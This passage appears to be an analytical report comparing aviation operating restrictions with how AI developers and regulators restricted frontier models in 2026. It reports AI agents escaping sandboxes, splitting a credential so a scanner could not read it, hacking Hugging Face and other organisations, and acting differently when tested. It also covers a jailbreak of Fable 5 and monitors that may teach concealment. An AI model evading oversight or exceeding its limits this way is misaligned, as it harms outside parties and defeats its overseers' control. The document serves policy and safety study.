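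| Everything | Withdrawing or deleting the model | Grounding |

When misuse takes only one prompt, a cap on prompts works like a cut in flying hours, which does not make each flight safer. A low cap does more against agents, AI systems that work through long tasks by themselves, because it stops them partway.

O'Brien and colleagues prefer targeted limits because a shutdown breaks the products customers have built on a model. Some customers would move to a competitor, and in certain industries people could die. These harms grow as more businesses depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on either. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeated the list and added that developers need thresholds for using it and continuous logging.

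One of the invented cases in *Deployment Corrections* shows where a targeted limit fails. A company considers keeping its model available only to trusted customers, but removes it for everyone because attackers could break into those customers' accounts.

Recent comparisons between AI and aviation focus on institutions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the 737 MAX to argue that whoever checks an AI company's safety must be independent of it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that strict rules for aviation software helped the industry innovate by making liability clearer. *Beyond Training* (2026) recommends separating operators, regulators and accident investigators, as aviation does, because operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. It also warns that no earlier industry offers a complete template. Operating restrictions have other requirements, which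 the events of 2026 tested.

### What developers did in 2026

The year's clearest halt of an AI system began as a restriction on who could use it. On 9 June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5. It also gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off access for everyone. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. An airworthiness directive, by contrast, has to describe the unsafe condition.

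The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could do the same, and that its own Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, though other researchers could repeat the test. The company also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests went to an older model. The government lifted its order on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

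OpenAI restricted several models that summer, mostly inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI ran the model in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting the outside world. In one test, the model was instructed to post results only to Slack, an internal messaging service, but the benchmark's own instructions called for posting on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. After an hour, the model had found a weakness in the sandbox, and it posted the results on GitHub.

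In another test, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential. The model split the credential into two pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never read the complete credential. OpenAI paused internal use, wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session, and then restored limited access.

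To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught considerably more than before. Staff judged everything it missed to be of low severity, including a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end if it had not timed out. Boeing's engineers made the same kind of judgement about the MD-11's split bearings. OpenAI may well be right about its own cases, but its judgement did not need the agreement of anyone outside the company.

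Also in July, OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week later. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, which OpenAI later deactivated.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company next stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the stopped work one task at a time and let some resume under new controls. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on the models it was preparing for release.

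OpenAI restricted its next model, GPT-6 Astra, because of what it could do, although the model had no part in the attack. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reported that Astra did reach that level, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released Astra two days later. It limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and warned that the safeguards might block legitimate work.

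The Press Trust of India reported that in late September OpenAI announced a wider pause after an agent got past a network filter during a training run. The pause covered all other training, testing and use of the company's most capable models with tools.

These events are weak evidence of how disruptive it would be to halt a model that millions of people depend on, because most of the halts affected OpenAI's own research and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. There is a better estimate for restrictions. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring needs computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. If a developer with a fixed supply of computers monitored everything, it would therefore lose about a sixth of its output, whereas a halt would stop all of it.

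### The EU's power to restrict a model

The European Commission can impose its own restrictions. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use three powers that the EU's AI Act gives it over providers of general-purpose models.

- Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91*, it can demand documents and information.
- Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts, and request access that extends to the source code.
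- Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, it can request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

Article 93 allows measures ranging from a mild limit to a recall, much as Part 39 lets the FAA impose anything from a flight manual page to a grounding. Under the Act these measures are requests, but a provider that ignores one can be fined. The Commission's AI Office may first open a "structured dialogue". If the provider then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding, similar to how the FAA makes a manufacturer's bulletin mandatory. Article 93 has no equivalent of the FAA's guideline values, so a provider cannot predict how much risk would lead to a restriction.

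The Commission began with information requests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first ones to 29 August, while Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests concerned safety, outside evaluation and monitoring, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

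OpenAI and Anthropic each received two information requests from the Commission and had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents of its own, in which a misconfigured test gave Claude real internet access and Claude broke into three organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the information requests. The Commission has not announced any restriction on a model under Article 93.

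Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents because it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission could act only after the escape, whereas the FAA can restrict every aircraft of a design before a second one fails. A power to restrict sales also does little about a model that its developer uses only internally, and OpenAI's failures occurred during internal use.

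### The conditions behind an aircraft restriction

An operating restriction on an aircraft works best under seven conditions, and few of the aircraft cases met them all.

| Condition | Aircraft case that met it | Aircraft case that lacked it | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers have located the fault | Boeing 787 engine blades | MD-11 in November 2025 | For a safeguard, often; for the model's behaviour, rarely |
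| The danger follows a measurable condition | Altitude, on older Boeing 737s | Freezing drizzle, on the ATR | Partly |
| Service hours give an estimate of the risk | Robinson R22 | Boeing 737 MAX | No |
| The restricted object does not respond to the limit | All of them | None | Not for the most capable models |
| Someone can check compliance | Engine speed, on the Airbus A220 | DC-10 cargo door | By the developer, but hardly by outsiders |
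| An independent regulator decides | H225 in Britain and Norway | DC-10 cargo door before 1974 | Rarely |
| A correction is in prospect | Airbus A320 software | ATR after 1996 | Quick partial ones |

### Locating the fault

AI developers can find a hole in a safeguard much more easily than they can find the cause of a model's behaviour. Anthropic knew which technique had got past Fable 5's classifier and trained a new classifier against it in about two weeks. OpenAI found that its long-horizon model lost track of instructions during long tasks. Training improved this, but no engineer could remove a part that made the model look for gaps in its sandbox.

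A mechanic can pin a 767's thrust reverser shut, and it then stays shut whatever the crew does. Astra's hacking ability, however, remains in the model, so the safeguards have to detect each attempt to use it. O'Brien and colleagues note that a common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing its ability to produce them.

Cutting a model off from the internet, like the Electra's speed limit, does not require knowing the cause of the problem. It protects outsiders whether the problem comes from a malicious user, a misread instruction or something nobody has thought of. But the barrier is software, and the models that most need one are the best at finding software flaws. KultureGeek reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped through a previously unknown flaw in OpenAI's internal systems.

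### Measuring the dangerous condition

A developer can check whether a model has internet access, which tools it can use, how long a session has lasted and how many prompts a user has sent. These checks are as easy as reading an altimeter. It is much harder to tell whether a request is malicious, because a defender and an attacker may both ask a model to find the flaws in the same program.

Anthropic deals with this through what it calls a safety margin. Its classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. When harmful requests are rare, most of the blocked requests can be harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. These rates are invented, but Anthropic acknowledged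 that its new classifier flagged more harmless coding work than the old one. By contrast, the FAA replaced its ban on flying the ATR in any icing with a narrower rule after tests found a sign that crews could see.

For a long-running agent, the dangerous condition may not be visible in any single action. In the split-credential case, each step could pass a check of that step alone. OpenAI's monitor therefore has to infer what a whole sequence of actions is leading to, which takes judgement rather than an instrument reading.

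Someone also has to state the limit explicitly. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet. The agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet, and the institute considered this a possible contributing cause, according to OpenAI.

### Estimating the risk

FAA engineers can estimate the failure rate of a part that has never failed by dividing 0.693 by the fleet's flight hours. If a developer applied the same rule to an AI model that had completed 10,000 long sessions without a serious escape, the estimated rate would be about one escape in 14,400 sessions. If it then released the model and users ran a million sessions a day, it should expect about 69 escapes a day. It would need nearly 700,000 sessions without a serious escape to bring the estimate down to one a day. OpenAI reported in July that it had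 observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access to its long-horizon model, but it did not say how many sessions users had run.

More sessions would help only if future use resembled past use. Airlines fly the same design on much the same routes for decades, whereas AI developers update their models and users connect them to new tools. Past use is an even poorer guide when there are attackers, because a technique for getting round a safeguard can go from unknown to widespread as soon as someone publishes it. Failures are also not independent, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. Hundreds of agents took part in the Hugging Face attack.

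Anthropic has proposed scoring each bypass instead, based on how much the technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much skill it takes and how easily others could find it. The score would help a developer decide what to fix first, but it doesn't estimate the probability of harm, so it can't be used to decide how long a model may stay in service. It might still have helped in June. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored very low on what it adds to existing tools, and the government would have had to explain why it acted anyway.

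Aviation risk estimates can also be badly wrong, as the FAA's was for the 737 MAX. But the FAA at least had a formula that showed which input mattered most, and AI regulators have no equivalent.

### Systems that work around their limits

The aviation precedent fits weaker AI models better than the strongest ones. Pilots, mechanics and airlines may ignore or misunderstand a speed limit, but the aircraft does not search for a way past it. OpenAI's long-horizon model did search for ways past its limits. The company wrote that its earlier models would stop and return to the user when they met a barrier.

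Researchers have also found that models can behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about a model than a clean flight test is about an aircraft. A restriction on such a model has to be designed like security against an intruder, on the assumption that something will probe it for weaknesses.

Relying on monitoring can also make it less accurate, which is not true of an aircraft's altimeter. OpenAI's system examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports earlier OpenAI research in which such monitoring left some misbehaviour in place and could lead a model to conceal its aims.

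AI developers also have much less time to react than airlines, which had three days to add the 787's limits to their flight manuals. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something suspicious, and staff then have up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are expected to stop the run. The long-horizon model needed only about an hour to find a way out of the sandbox. Restrictions on such systems probably have to act automatically, even though that will mean more false alarms.

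### Checking the limit and deciding on it

AI developers have one advantage over aviation regulators: when a model runs on the developer's own computers, a new limit reaches every user at once. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models that developers have released for anyone to download, because limits on those are largely unenforceable. Fable 5 was halted for a different reason. Anthropic controlled access completely but could not check the condition the government set, so a limit on some users became a halt for all of them.

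Outsiders can see much less. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and use of its models with tools, so even the company had an incomplete record of what its models did. The Commission's powers to demand documents and evaluate models could give a regulator something like the access an FAA inspector has to maintenance records, if its staff can interpret the material. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that government agencies struggle to match private salaries and keep specialists, and it favours private auditors under public oversight. Auditors paid by developers would have a weaker form of the conflict of interest that the paper finds in Boeing's certification of its own aircraft.

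For most of the 2026 restrictions, the company that built the model decided when to restrict it and when to resume. The companies judged their own risks differently. Days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic cited a 186-page risk report to argue that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Regulators have disagreed in the same way over aircraft, but they do not sell the aircraft they regulate.

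The US order against Fable 5 came from outside Anthropic, but it shows that independence is not enough. The government published no finding that others could examine and no condition that the company could meet to end the order. Anthropic has since asked for a durable and transparent process that applies equally to all leading developers.

Officials may also reject restriction altogether. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of digital policy, acknowledged that companies' warnings about their own models might be marketing. But she argued that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Applied literally, that principle would have kept Astra off the market. OpenAI would answer that it withheld the dangerous functions and released the rest.

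If the Commission restricted an American AI model, it would be in a similar position to the European regulator that suspended the 737 MAX while the FAA still saw no reason to. That precedent favours letting the importing side decide for itself. Bloomberg expects EU proceedings to increase tension with the United States, where President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

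### Whether a correction is coming

A halt may be less disruptive for an AI model than for an aircraft, because the previous model is usually still available. Anthropic's other models kept running while Fable 5 was offline. The nearest aircraft case is the A320, whose operators reinstalled the earlier software in a few hours. The case for restricting a new model instead of halting it is weaker when its users can go back to a slightly older one. Going back helps less when the older model has the same flaw, or when customers have built products that only work with the new one.

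A lasting correction is harder to find for an AI system than for most aircraft. Lockheed could strengthen the Electra's engine mounts and show in a dive test that the vibration had gone. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. Each repair in 2026 dealt with the failure that had just occurred. The closest aircraft precedent is the ATR, whose crews still have to watch for ice on a side window three decades after the redesign. Developers should therefore plan for permanent restrictions and the cost of monitoring them.

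Aircraft also stay the same while engineers work on the repair. The restricted Electras were no faster in December 1960 than in March. By contrast, OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model with new safeguards in the summer, then in September released Astra, which it called its most capable broadly deployed model. A limit that works for one model may therefore be inadequate for the next. OpenAI acknowledged this in August by delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence that its safeguards worked.
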